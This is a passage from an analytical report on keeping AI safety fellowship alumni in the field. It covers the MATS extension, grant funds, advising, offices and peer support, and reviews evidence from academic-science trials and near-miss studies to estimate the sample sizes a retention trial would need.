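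The extension stipend is $7,680 a month, 20% more than in the winter 2027 main programme. Six months of stipends cost $46,080, and the autumn 2026 terms add $8,000 a month for computing, which brings the total to $94,080. When Kidd was raising money for 2026, he put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, which can hardly include an extension. MATS estimates that fellows now spend about 60% of their total time with the programme in the extension, so funders are paying mostly for the extension rather than the 12-week course. The extension resembles a fixed-term junior research post, and the research may justify much of the cost even if the extra months keep few additional people in the field.

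Paying fellows directly protects them from the kind of shortage that hit small grants in 2023. The drawback is that no outside funder has to judge the research any more. MATS relies instead on mentors' endorsements and double-blind reviews.

Fellows also use the extension to look for work. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, an account by someone who attended from January to March 2026, advises against applying for jobs during the main programme, because a strong mentor reference is worth more than time spent on applications. The account calls the extension the perfect time to search and reports that MATS is happy for people to leave early if they find a full-time job. The fellow suspects that MATS designed the extension this way so that people who need to pay rent don't take the first well-paid capabilities job they find.

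That is one fellow's guess about the purpose, but the arrangement makes sense. Someone with six months of income can turn down a job they have doubts about, and can leave the stipend when a better post appears. Because people can leave early, those left at the end will include the ones who have found it hardest to get hired. With a twelve-month extension, their unemployment would show up more than a year after the main programme, so a follow-up has to run for more than a year to detect it.

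MATS has adopted at least part of its 2025 proposals, since it now lists career advice and help with applications among what research managers can offer. It does not appear to have published a newer unemployment figure for people leaving the extension.

In August 2026 MATS also announced a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year, with the first group starting in early 2027. One track, Bridge, is open to MATS alumni who are temporarily unable to join a frontier AI company. Being unable to join one was the most common disappointment in 2024. Residents will get four to eight weeks of help with their next move when they finish. But Bridge requires a research record, so it will be of little use to a fellow who leaves the extension without a paper.

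## Grants, advising, offices and peer support after a programme

Many fellows never get an extension, and those who do need other support once it ends. They can apply for a grant, ask a career adviser for help, work from a shared office or join a support group. These options address different problems. A grant, for instance, helps someone who has run out of money but does little for someone who is lonely.

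### Grants for people between posts

The Long-Term Future Fund's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* reported in December 2024 that more than two thirds of each MATS cohort had usually applied to the fund for money when their stipends ended. The fund estimated that $1 million paid for about ten person-years of work. It planned to support fewer complete beginners and more people who already had some training.

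These grants varied a lot in size. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, list grants of about $15,000 to $62,000 for four months of research after MATS. A smaller sum can be enough for someone who already has a job offer. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, record a grant of $12,000 for two months of living expenses while the recipient waited to join an American think tank. That looks like good value, although some people in that position could have borrowed or lived on savings.

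Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, tried to set stipends about 30% below industry pay, so that good people wouldn't all leave for companies. After FTX collapsed, he wondered whether the fund should pay less and accept losing some of them, because lower stipends would make it easier to survive the next funding shortage.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in mid-2026. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers had other work they thought more valuable. Some of the grants they liked best, including grants to individuals, had also caused legal complications for the charity that housed the fund.

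EA Funds has launched the Transformative AI Fund as a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, which set aside about $0.9 million to start it. The new fund makes small grants to individuals and aims to accept applications at any time. The old fund's average grant was $34,600 in the year to March 2023, according to its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* The starting money would pay for about 26 grants of that size, a tenth as many as the old fund made that year. The new fund covers only AI, so nuclear researchers have one fewer place to apply, though the old fund mostly supported AI work by the end.

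Individuals can also apply to Lightcone Commons, which Habryka started and which expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round. But it plans a round only about every three months, a long wait for someone whose stipend is about to end. The old fund's median response time in 2022 and early 2023 was 29 days.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays for activities including graduate study, unpaid internships and periods of independent study, in any country. Coefficient Giving says it usually decides within six weeks. It looks for people who couldn't otherwise find enough money, which should increase the difference its grants make.

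It has published the stories of four recipients, all of whom went on to relevant work. Bryce Cai had a grant for three to six months of retraining in AI safety, used it to take an internship at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and now works there full-time. He estimates that he would have made the move several months later without the grant. Cecil Abungu, who is doing a doctorate on law and AI at Cambridge, says that without his grant he would probably have had to do other work to fund the doctorate, so the grant may have protected years of research.

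Coefficient Giving chose these four stories, which don't show how many other recipients left the field. It already requires grantees to report any other income during the grant. If it also asked them what they were doing two years later, it could calculate a retention rate.

### How the fund's early grantees did

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, assessed 23 grants that the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. He left out five others because of possible conflicts of interest. For each grant, he briefly searched Google and two forums where people in the field publish, then judged whether the project had done as well as expected. He contacted few of the grantees.

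| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere gives a success rate of 30% to 40%, but in his table 11 of the 23 grants (48%), which received 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. If all six projects with unknown outcomes succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Sempere at first assumed that projects with no trace online had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

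He was rating projects, and a project's success is weak evidence of whether the grantee stayed in the field. A researcher can publish a good paper and then join a bank, or abandon a bad project for a safety job. His successes included a YouTube channel about AI alignment, whose average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and a community centre in Moscow that the grant kept open.

Sempere found that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. This supports the fund's later preference for people with some training, but that preference also favours people who could afford to work unpaid first, unless a fellowship has given them the experience.

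The fund's later reports describe outcomes for a few grants at a time. Gabriel Mukobi, for example, received $40,680 for a master's degree at Stanford, finished three months early and got into four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to. The managers had judged him a more promising candidate than a borderline MATS graduate, partly because a master's degree offers more social support than independent research. Zhang and colleagues warn that the grants they highlight are probably not typical. The fund's former chair, assessing her own work in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, guesses that the fund has done a fair amount of good overall.

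The fund's records would allow a much better test. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold. The threshold rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and had reached 2.9 by August 2023. An applicant with an average of 2.3 would have got a grant in October 2022 but not in December. Bergal and colleagues estimate that a threshold of 2.5 would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022.

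FTX collapsed in the same month as the increase, and other funding became scarcer for everyone, so comparing people with the same score before and after the increase would also pick up the effects of those changes. Comparing people just above and just below the threshold in the same months would avoid this problem. The Long-Term Future Fund says its scores are imprecise except near the threshold, but this comparison only needs the scores near it. Because the fund received hundreds of applications a year, this would also take much less time than the similar comparison for the MATS extension. Now that the fund has closed, someone would have to get permission to use the scores and look up the applicants.

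### Final grants

A funder can also make a final grant, which pays an independent researcher for a few months on the understanding that they will use the time to find other work. MacArthur did something similar for organisations when it stopped funding work on nuclear risk. It is hard to tell how many individuals have received final grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. Applicants usually wrote the short descriptions in its grant lists, so a grant that the managers meant to be the last would look like any other.

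A 2023 example shows why final grants could be worthwhile. To illustrate its decisions, the fund described a hypothetical applicant with a computer science doctorate who had already received a retraining grant, without substantial results, and now wanted $85,000 for a year of a different kind of safety research. The fund would have supported this person only under its old, lower threshold. A three-month final grant at the same rate would cost about $21,000 and give the applicant time to look for a job. This would be kinder than a sudden rejection and cheaper than another year of research that may not work out.

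The funder would have to say clearly that the money was ending, since people who hope for a renewal may not start applying elsewhere. It should also judge these grants by whether recipients found suitable work anywhere, not by the share who stayed in the field.

### Advice and references

Career advisers help people who don't know which jobs exist or which would suit them. 80,000 Hours advises people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems, and Successif focuses on experienced professionals moving into AI safety. Many alumni asked for job recommendations in the 2024 MATS survey, so there is some demand for this kind of help.

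Career advice can do more good when some jobs are vacant. Suppose 100 fellows compete for 35 research posts while ten generalist jobs remain unfilled. Coaching all 100 for research interviews still leaves 65 without a post. But if an adviser finds ten who would make good programme managers and persuades them to apply, 45 people can have jobs. Advisers are most useful when they direct people to work they hadn't considered.

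An advising service with more applicants than it can take on could measure its effect by offering some of its places by lottery and following up everyone who entered.

Hiring managers proposed to MATS that mentors fill in a standard form assessing each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would mainly help good fellows whose mentors are little known. If each form took an hour, mentors would spend 120 hours on a cohort of 120.

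A form on which mentors assess fellows for employers would be of little use if mentors praised everyone, and they rated the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort generously. Mentors could state whether the fellow was in the top quarter of everyone they had supervised, and the form could show the employer how often that mentor had said yes.

Independence is the quality employers most want to know about, and it will be the hardest to assess. Some of the same managers complained that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish researchers who can work alone from those who do well only under close supervision. An assessment written at the end of an extension would probably be more useful than one after 12 weeks.

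### Offices and regular contact

A shared office is an obvious remedy for people who have the money to continue but nobody to work beside. One alumnus told MATS that the programme had led to a place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for safety researchers, through which they made friends in several organisations who passed on information. Another had found independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said that contacts from MATS had made a huge difference.

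In the same survey, 82% of respondents said their peers had been the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of it, compared with 72% for mentorship. Those peers go to different cities when the fellowship ends, which may explain why alumni miss company.

Offices can be fairly cheap. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $50,000 towards a year of running a London hub for people in effective altruism. It also gave an Israeli group of more than 100 researchers $40,000 to cover rent, computing and food. The *Long-Term Future Fund* page on Manifund, a site where projects raise money, lists $10,500 for an office in Serbia that offers cheap desks to safety researchers. Serbia has favorable visa rules, so the office could help people who can't stay in London or Berkeley.

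It is hard to tell whether a desk at LISA helps people stay in the field, because those who take one usually have a grant or a job already, and the published MATS results don't compare alumni who had a desk with those who worked at home. An office with more suitable applicants than desks could assign the desks by lottery and compare how many applicants with and without one were still in the field a year later.

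An office may also be the wrong kind of support for some people. The resident who burned out at Constellation had plenty of colleagues and could hardly get away from them. A desk among other safety researchers might help a researcher in Auckland a lot, but someone in Berkeley might benefit more from friends who work on something else.

Alumni who can't move can still keep in touch. A Slack group costs almost nothing, but people who are drifting away are likely to be the first to stop reading it. Reunions reach fewer people and cost more, though not always much more. The fund spent only $10,000 on one research retreat because it covered just travel and housing. A manager or fellow researcher can also check in regularly, as MATS research managers do. The fund also gave $10,000 to someone who offered alignment researchers one-to-one conversations about improving their work.

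Contact between alumni may work better when they have something to do together. In an online discussion of mental health in AI safety, someone from another safety-critical industry described working groups where people from different organisations met regularly to discuss technical problems. This person no longer felt alone with a difficult problem, even though the groups weren't meant as emotional support. Alumni who work on similar questions could set up such groups at almost no cost, and these might appeal to people who would never join a support group.

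### Therapy groups and coaching

Rethink Wellbeing runs groups in which participants work through methods from cognitive behavioural therapy with a trained peer instead of a therapist. The groups address burnout, stress and similar problems, mostly among people in effective altruism. A grant currently makes them free. Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead estimates from earlier cohorts that the programme could add 4 to 8 productive hours a week.

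On a 40-hour week, that would be an increase of 10% to 20%, which is a lot for a free course. The true effect is probably smaller, because people tend to join such a group when they feel unusually bad, and many would have recovered somewhat without it. Suppose a researcher who normally has 34 productive hours a week signs up during a bad month with only 28, and has 35 three months later. The researcher would report a gain of seven hours, but six of them would have come back anyway.

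Dropouts can also distort the result. If 20 of 30 participants finish and report six extra hours each, while the ten who quit gained nothing, the average gain across all 30 is four hours rather than six. The 20 also have to guess how productive they were before, and they may guess too low because they have put weeks of effort into the course and want to believe it worked.

Rethink Wellbeing could check this by randomly assigning volunteers to the next cohort or the one after it, then comparing the two groups before the later cohort starts. Everyone would eventually get a place. But the trial would measure only the short-term effect, and more productive hours don't necessarily keep someone in the field. To find out whether people stay, it would need to offer some of them a different kind of help and follow both groups for a year or two.

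Therapists and coaches seem to have room for more clients, despite the many difficulties people reported in Greenberg's survey. A coach who had worked with people in effective altruism for nearly five years said that perhaps a dozen people had enquired outside conferences, and fewer than half of them had become clients. One directory lists 80 providers. Rethink Wellbeing also says its main difficulty is reaching people.

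Rethink Wellbeing's groups are free, so cost can't be the whole explanation. Some people may not have heard of the groups. Others may not think trouble switching off from work is a reason to seek help, or may feel guilty about spending an hour a week on themselves. The help available may also be the wrong kind. One person with AI-related anxiety found the existing directories of limited use and wanted therapists who already understood the field.

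This is only one coach, who admits to not trying very hard to find clients, so other coaches may well be full. A future survey could ask people with difficulties whether they had looked for help and what had stopped them. Meanwhile, employers could pay for a few sessions during working hours, which would deal with both the cost and the guilt.

### Can help for individuals create jobs?

Most of this support helps people compete for jobs that already exist. Even if grants, advice and therapy made all 2,300 fellows in the rough calculation for 2026 more determined to stay, there would still be only 800 openings. More people would spend longer waiting for a job, and some of them would have been better off leaving sooner.

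Bridging money supports someone until a job starts. It doesn't add permanent posts, but it can keep a good candidate available until one opens. It also funds research in the meantime, so a grant for independent work is in effect a temporary post without a supervisor. The Long-Term Future Fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and Smith's team published well-regarded work on a method for finding out what happens inside language models. Linch Zhang believes that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported to work on the same method.

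That argument is strongest for people with an offer or a good research record. For someone with neither, a six-month bridge grant may only postpone the same decision, and a final grant would probably help them more.

New organisations can create more jobs. Jessica Rumbelow, who had done well-known research at MATS, received $195,000 from the fund to start an AI research organisation, Leap Laboratories. Jeffrey Ladish received $98,000 for the first six months of Palisade Research, which planned to demonstrate dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers and hire two part-time assistants. Much smaller grants can help earlier. The fund spent $2,300 on a weekend where people planning a new organisation looked for co-founders. Incubators provide this early help more systematically. They help founders find partners, give them advice and often provide some starting money.

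In an invented example, $200,000 can either pay two independent researchers for a year or start one organisation. If one in four new organisations survives and employs eight people three years later, each grant to start one produces two jobs on average. Those jobs can last much longer than a year, though other donors will have to pay the salaries.

Starting a new organisation may also make the shortage of supervisors worse. If an experienced researcher leaves a safety organisation to start another, the old one can supervise fewer junior researchers, and the new one may not be ready to hire any for a year. Expanding an existing organisation can avoid some of this. One grant of $26,800 paid someone for three or four months to help set up an AI governance division at an American think tank, which presumably already had managers and an office.

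EA Funds expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it. It is raising money for its own fund, which may bias its forecast, but the Long-Term Future Fund also expected donors who work at AI companies to have billions of dollars to give. If they are right, helping an alumnus start an organisation could do more for retention than helping ten others apply to existing ones. But many of the new organisations will close within a few years if the money doesn't come, and their staff will be applying for grants again.

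## What trials and natural experiments in academic science show

Nobody seems to have compared fellowship alumni who received a grant, coaching or a desk with similar alumni who didn't. In academic science, researchers have made such comparisons for grants and mentoring, sometimes with thousands of people and more than ten years of follow-up. Scientists differ from AI safety fellows, but the results give a rough idea of how much this kind of support can do.

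### How many scientists stop publishing

Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, followed 142,776 scientists who first published in 2000 and 232,843 who first published in 2010. All worked in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine in one of the 38 mostly rich countries of the OECD, and had at least two papers. The table combines the counts for men and women.

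| Years since first publication | Stopped publishing, 2000 cohort | Stopped publishing, 2010 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 36% |
| 9 | 45% | 58% |
| 10 | 48% | Not yet known |
| 19 | 68% | Not yet known |

Over the first five years, the older cohort lost about 7% a year and the younger one about 9%. The rough calculation of AI safety job openings assumed 10%, which would be a plausible rate in ordinary science.

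Part of the difference between the cohorts may come from the method. The data end in 2022, and Kwiek and Szymula counted people as having left if their last paper appeared in 2018 or earlier. Someone in the older cohort who paused after nine years had 14 more years to publish again, while someone in the younger cohort had only four. The difference at five years is more reliable because both groups had plenty of time to return.

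A scientist who stops publishing may still be teaching, running a laboratory or doing research for a company. Kwiek and Szymula used publications because no worldwide record of academic employment exists. Many they counted as leavers had probably never planned an academic career. The steepest losses came in the first four years, when many people are finishing doctorates. In medicine, 42% of German women in the 2000 cohort were still publishing after ten years, compared with 72% of Portuguese women. German medical students often write a doctoral thesis before going to work in a hospital, which may explain some of the difference.

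Publications would be an even worse measure of who stays in the existential risk field. A fellow who writes two papers and then joins a government institute to test AI models has stayed in the field but might never publish again.

Funders who track their own alumni report much higher retention. Mellors-Bourne, Boddy and Jonsas (2025), in *Career tracking of British Academy funded early-career researchers*, surveyed people who had held a three-year postdoctoral fellowship in the humanities or social sciences since 1986, and 74% responded. More than 80% of those in work were at universities, and 91% had a permanent post.

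The response rate was 74%, so non-response alone leaves a range of 26 percentage points, about half as wide as for the 2024 MATS survey. Mellors-Bourne and colleagues acknowledge that they under-represented alumni outside academia. They could invite only 1,144 people, including alumni of a second scheme, although this scheme alone has funded more than 1,500. Since the British Academy picks outstanding people who already have doctorates, many would surely have stayed without the fellowship.

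The Careers Research & Advisory Centre (CRAC), which ran that survey, has also followed research fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. CRAC's *Tracking the Careers of Royal Society Research Fellows* (2025) announces the second round of a project that began in 2017. Repeated rounds can pick up people who leave late, whom a single survey can easily miss.

People may be most likely to leave when their money runs out. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 researchers who had won their first major grant from one of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. By 2016, 57% had won another major grant. Among first-time grant holders in general, losses were fastest four to five years after the award, and these grants last up to five years. A count taken in year three would have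 missed most of the losses, just as a count taken during a MATS extension would.

### Comparing people on either side of a funding line

Several studies of grants have used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. If many more of the applicants just above the funding line than just below it are still in the field five years later, the grant probably caused the difference.

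Funders don't always follow the scores exactly, so the calculation has to allow for exceptions:

effect of the grant = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) ÷ (*F*₁ − *F*₀)

Here *R* is the share of applicants still in the field, *F* is the share who got the grant, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean just above and just below the line. In an invented example, 95% of applicants just above the line and 15% of those just below it get the grant. Five years later, 75% of the first group and 63% of the second are still in the field. The difference in retention is 12 points, but crossing the line raises the chance of a grant by only 80 points, so the effect of the grant is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 points.

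The method works only if applicants can't control which side of the line they land on, and if nothing else changes at the line. If a programme officer moves favourites over it, the two groups are no longer alike. Researchers can check for this by looking for an unusual cluster of scores just above the line and by comparing the groups' earlier careers. Even if the groups pass these checks, the result applies only to borderline applicants, as with MATS admissions.

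### Near misses at the NIH

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, used this approach on applications made between 1990 and 2005 for the NIH's main grant for independent researchers, which paid an average of $1.3 million over five years. They looked at junior scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years and whose scores fell within five points of the funding line. The 561 near-winners and 623 near-misses did not differ significantly on any of ten characteristics, including publications and citations.

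Narrowly missing a single NIH grant raised an applicant's chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good by about 12.6 percentage points over the next ten years. The gap between near-miss applicants and winners was already 11.2 points in the first year and was still 11.8 points in the seventh, after the winners' grants would have ended. This is a strikingly large effect for one decision, given that the applicants had trained for many years and scored within a few points of winning.

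"Disappearing" meant no longer applying for or receiving NIH grants. Some of these scientists may have found other funders, worked on a colleague's grant or moved to industry, so 12.6 points is probably too high an estimate of how many left research.

The near-misses who stayed published about as many papers as the near-winners, but their papers were cited more. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the near-winners' papers. Wang and colleagues suggest that failure may have taught these scientists something or made them try harder.

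A simpler explanation is that the weaker near-misses had left. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the near-winners with the least successful papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-misses still did better, so they concluded that the departures could not fully explain the gap.

This test would fail if the two groups left for different reasons. For example, 30% of near-winners might leave, mostly because of family or a move, while 42% of near-misses leave, mostly because their research is going badly. Removing the weakest near-winners would make the percentages equal, but the remaining near-misses would still be more strongly selected for research success. The estimated effects on citations are also only just statistically significant. The evidence that rejection drives people away is much stronger than the evidence that it improves those who stay, and Wang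 and colleagues themselves warn against putting obstacles in the way of junior scientists.

A fellowship could still use the result when rejected applicants reapply. Applying again a year after narrowly missing a place is, if anything, a good sign, and selectors shouldn't hold the earlier rejection against the applicant.

### Dutch researchers who stopped applying

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) found that rejected scientists may stop competing for grants without leaving science. The study examined a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who had recently finished a doctorate. The funder ranked the applicants and paid strictly in that order, which allows an unusually clean comparison between those just above and just below the cutoff. The same funder also offered a mid-career grant of up to €800,000, so Bol and his colleagues could see who applied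 again.

| Later outcome | Just missed the first grant | Just won the first grant |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won the first grant collected about €180,000 more in later grants than those who narrowly lost. Yet winning did not noticeably increase their publications or citations. The "Matthew effect" in the title is the tendency of early success to bring more success, even for people who were no better to begin with.

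Among applicants for the mid-career grant, 44% of the earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25% of the earlier losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won the grant instead of 10%. By this calculation, the losers' lower application rate explains about 5 points of the 16-point gap between the groups, or about 8 points using the winners' success rate. Discouragement therefore probably accounts for a third to half of the gap, and a lower chance of success for the rest.

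Bol and colleagues found that the losers had stayed in academia and in the country but had entered fewer competitions. This is another reason to doubt that everyone who disappeared from the NIH's records had left science.

British medical research shows a similar pattern. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that winners of early awards later attracted more research income than applicants who lost, but that their academic output was no different overall. Women who won, however, gained more citations and influence than women who lost.

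Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which fellowships could easily copy at almost no cost. An applicant whom Pivotal ranks 30th for 25 places gets the same bad news as one it ranks 800th, and may draw the same conclusion. A programme could pick its 100 closest rejections, tell a random half of them that they were close, and see how many in each half applied for a safety job or fellowship within a year. An email will do far less than a €250,000 grant, but it costs so little that even a small effect would justify it. The programme should send it only to applicants who were close, because false encouragement could lead the others to spend months on useless applications.

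### American postdoctoral fellowships

The closest academic equivalent to a fellowship extension may be the NIH's postdoctoral fellowship, which pays a researcher who has finished a doctorate to develop a project under a mentor. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues studied people who applied for one between 1996 and 2008. Their 2018 working paper, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, estimated that the fellowship raised the chance of later winning an NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. The published version, *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (2023), lowered the estimate to 4.0 to 6.3 points. For the NIH's main independent grant, the estimate fell from a range of 4.6 to 6.1 points to a range of 2.6 to 4.6.

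The researchers compared each fellow with a rejected applicant who had a similar score and, in the fullest version of the analysis, a similar age, degree and background. They decided against a regression discontinuity because they thought NIH staff had too much discretion for the method to work. Staff considered each institute's priorities and the quality of the training as well as the scores, and about one application in eight received a decision that didn't follow the order of the scores.

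Matching can't account for differences that nobody recorded. If staff could tell from a proposal which applicants were most determined, the fellows would have been more likely to succeed anyway. The estimates also depend on which characteristics the researchers matched on. When they used a smaller sample and matched on the score alone, the estimated effect on later research awards was 1.5 points, and the true effect could have been zero.

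Before matching, 26.6% of fellows and 16.5% of rejected applicants in the main sample later won a research award, a gap of about 10 points. The matched estimates are 40% to 60% of that gap, so much of the fellowship's apparent benefit came from who was selected. The publication rate of MATS's extension fellows is 16 points higher than that of its other fellows, and selection could well explain a similar share of that difference.

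Heggeness and colleagues put the cost of a two-year fellowship at about $120,000. If a fellowship raises the chance of later winning an NIH research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, the NIH spends between $1.9 million and $3 million for each additional person who wins one. This isn't the cost of keeping one person in science, because the money also pays for two years of research and many people without NIH awards have good scientific careers. But it suggests that even prestigious fellowships may change only a few careers.

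The effect is small partly because rejected applicants often found another way to continue, such as a post on their mentor's grant. The study therefore compares a fellowship with a mixture of other options, many of them paid research jobs. Funding might have a considerably larger effect for an AI safety fellow who would otherwise have no research job.

### A randomised trial of mentoring

The best evidence on support other than money comes from economics. The American Economic Association offered mentoring workshops to female junior faculty, mostly at research universities. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) describes the programme and its early results. At each two-day workshop, groups of four or five women with similar research interests met one or two senior economists and spent about an hour discussing each participant's paper or grant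 proposal. Panels covered publishing, grants, teaching and the rules for getting tenure (a permanent academic post).

More women applied than the workshops could take, so the organisers grouped suitable applicants by research area and chose participants at random within each group. In *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020) followed 202 women who were offered a place and 163 who were turned away, from six workshops between 2004 and 2014. They recorded the women's jobs in autumn 2018 and traced all but seven of the 365. The intervals in the table come from the study's standard errors.

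| Outcome | Average for the whole sample | Effect of the workshop, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured or on the way to tenure | 74% | +11 | 0 to 22 |
| Last known job outside academia | 23% | −10 | −20 to 1 |
| Tenure at any institution | 55% | −5 | −17 to 6 |
| Tenure at one of the world's top 50 | 13% | +9 | 1 to 17 |
| Tenure outside the top 200 | 19% | −12 | −22 to −2 |

The workshops seem to have kept more women in academic careers. They did not increase the share with tenure, but more of the participants who had tenure were at highly ranked institutions. Participants also published about 1.6 more papers before the tenure decision. The extra papers explain part of the effect at highly ranked institutions. Ginther and colleagues think contacts, role models and knowledge of how the system works may explain some of the rest.

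An 11-point gain is remarkably large for two days, and probably an overestimate. With this much random error, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 16 points or more. When a small trial finds a significant effect, the estimate tends to be too high, because a lower one would not have been significant. The researchers also tested many outcomes, and corrected their results in 2020 after finding an error in the data.

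Still, the workshops took little of senior people's time. If the true effect were only 5 percentage points, the 202 places would have kept about ten women in academic careers. With one mentor for every three participants, that would have taken about 135 days of mentors' time, or about two weeks for each woman kept, which is less than it takes to supervise one junior researcher for a year.

The trial also had practical problems that a fellowship should expect. Of the 163 women turned away, 42 applied again and 28 eventually got a place, which made the two groups more alike. Ginther and colleagues therefore compared the groups as originally assigned, then adjusted for how many in each had attended, much as researchers adjust for exceptions at a funding line. In 2006, random assignment happened to place every applicant from a top-ten department in the workshop.

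Blau and colleagues found little effect after one year, but after five years the participants in the first workshop had about three more publications each than the women turned away. Stated plans did not reliably predict who would stay in academia. In the first three workshops, more than 92% of each group intended to be in academia ten years later, yet almost a quarter of the full sample ended up outside it.

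### How far these results apply to fellowships

Women in the economics trial were about 33, had finished their doctorates three years earlier, and most had a job that could become permanent. The workshop helped them succeed in that job. A MATS or ERA alumnus living on a four-month grant has no such job, and advice about promotion will not create one. The results are more relevant to alumni in the first year or two of a safety job or a doctorate.

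A similar workshop would be easy to organise for those alumni. A programme could invite them back six months after they start, put them in groups of four or five by research topic, and ask a senior researcher from another organisation to discuss their work. The mentor might later be a referee or an employer. The workshop would probably help most those who work remotely or in small organisations, since they have few other chances to meet senior researchers. But all the participants in the trial were women in a profession dominated by men, and they may have had more to gain from such contacts than the average fellow.

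Age also affects whether keeping someone in the field counts as success. The NIH postdoctoral applicants were 31 on average and had spent years preparing for research, whereas some existential risk fellows are undergraduates trying the subject for a summer, and a few of them should leave.

Rejection could be more harmful in existential risk research because the field is small. A biologist who loses one NIH competition can usually join someone else's laboratory, since there are thousands. An AI safety researcher may have only two or three realistic funders, so one rejection is more likely to end their career. But machine-learning engineers can earn a great deal elsewhere, and a modest grant may not persuade them to stay. It isn't clear whether funding would improve retention more or less in AI safety than it did at the NIH.

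Fellowship programs also can't wait 14 years for results. Since their alumni change contracts every few months, differences in retention should appear sooner than among assistant professors. Measuring retention two years after the support ends seems reasonable, but six months would be too soon.

### How many fellows a trial would need

Suppose a programme offers some alumni a year of mentoring and wants to know whether this raises retention from 80% to 90%. It draws lots to decide who gets a place. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately:

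*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The retention rates without and with mentoring are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when mentoring has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With rates of 0.8 and 0.9, this gives:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01 = 196

The trial needs 196 people in each group, or 392 in total. This number depends heavily on the size of the effect the trial is designed to detect.

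| Retention without support | Retention with support | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 902 |
| 80% | 90% | 196 |
| 80% | 95% | 73 |
| 60% | 70% | 353 |

If the true gain is only five points, about what the NIH fellowships achieved for later awards, the trial would need 1,804 people. Most programmes will train fewer than that in a decade.

Even the trial with 392 people is too large for one small programme. ERA, with 24 fellows in its summer cohort, would need 17 cohorts of that size. MATS could recruit enough people from four cohorts of 120, or a little over a year's intake. If ERA, Pivotal, PIBBSS and GovAI's Washington fellowship each contributed one cohort per round, they would have about 90 people per round and need five rounds. All four programmes would have to offer the same support and use the same definition of staying in the field.

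These numbers hold only if everyone takes part and nobody in the comparison group gets the support. If 17% of that group did get it, as in the economics trial, the expected difference would shrink from 10 points to 8.3, and each group would need about 273 people. If the programmes also lost track of a fifth of the alumni, each group would have to start with about 341. Drawing lots separately within each programme would prevent an accident like the one in 2006, when all the applicants from top departments landed in the same group.

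Competition for jobs could make even a large, well-run trial misleading. Suppose 200 alumni get coaching and 200 don't, and that 160 in each group would have stayed without it. If the coaching helps ten people win jobs that would otherwise have gone to people in the comparison group, 170 coached alumni stay and 150 of the others do. The measured effect would be 10 percentage points, although 320 people stay either way. To check for this, the programmes could ask employers who their second choice was and find out what that person did instead.
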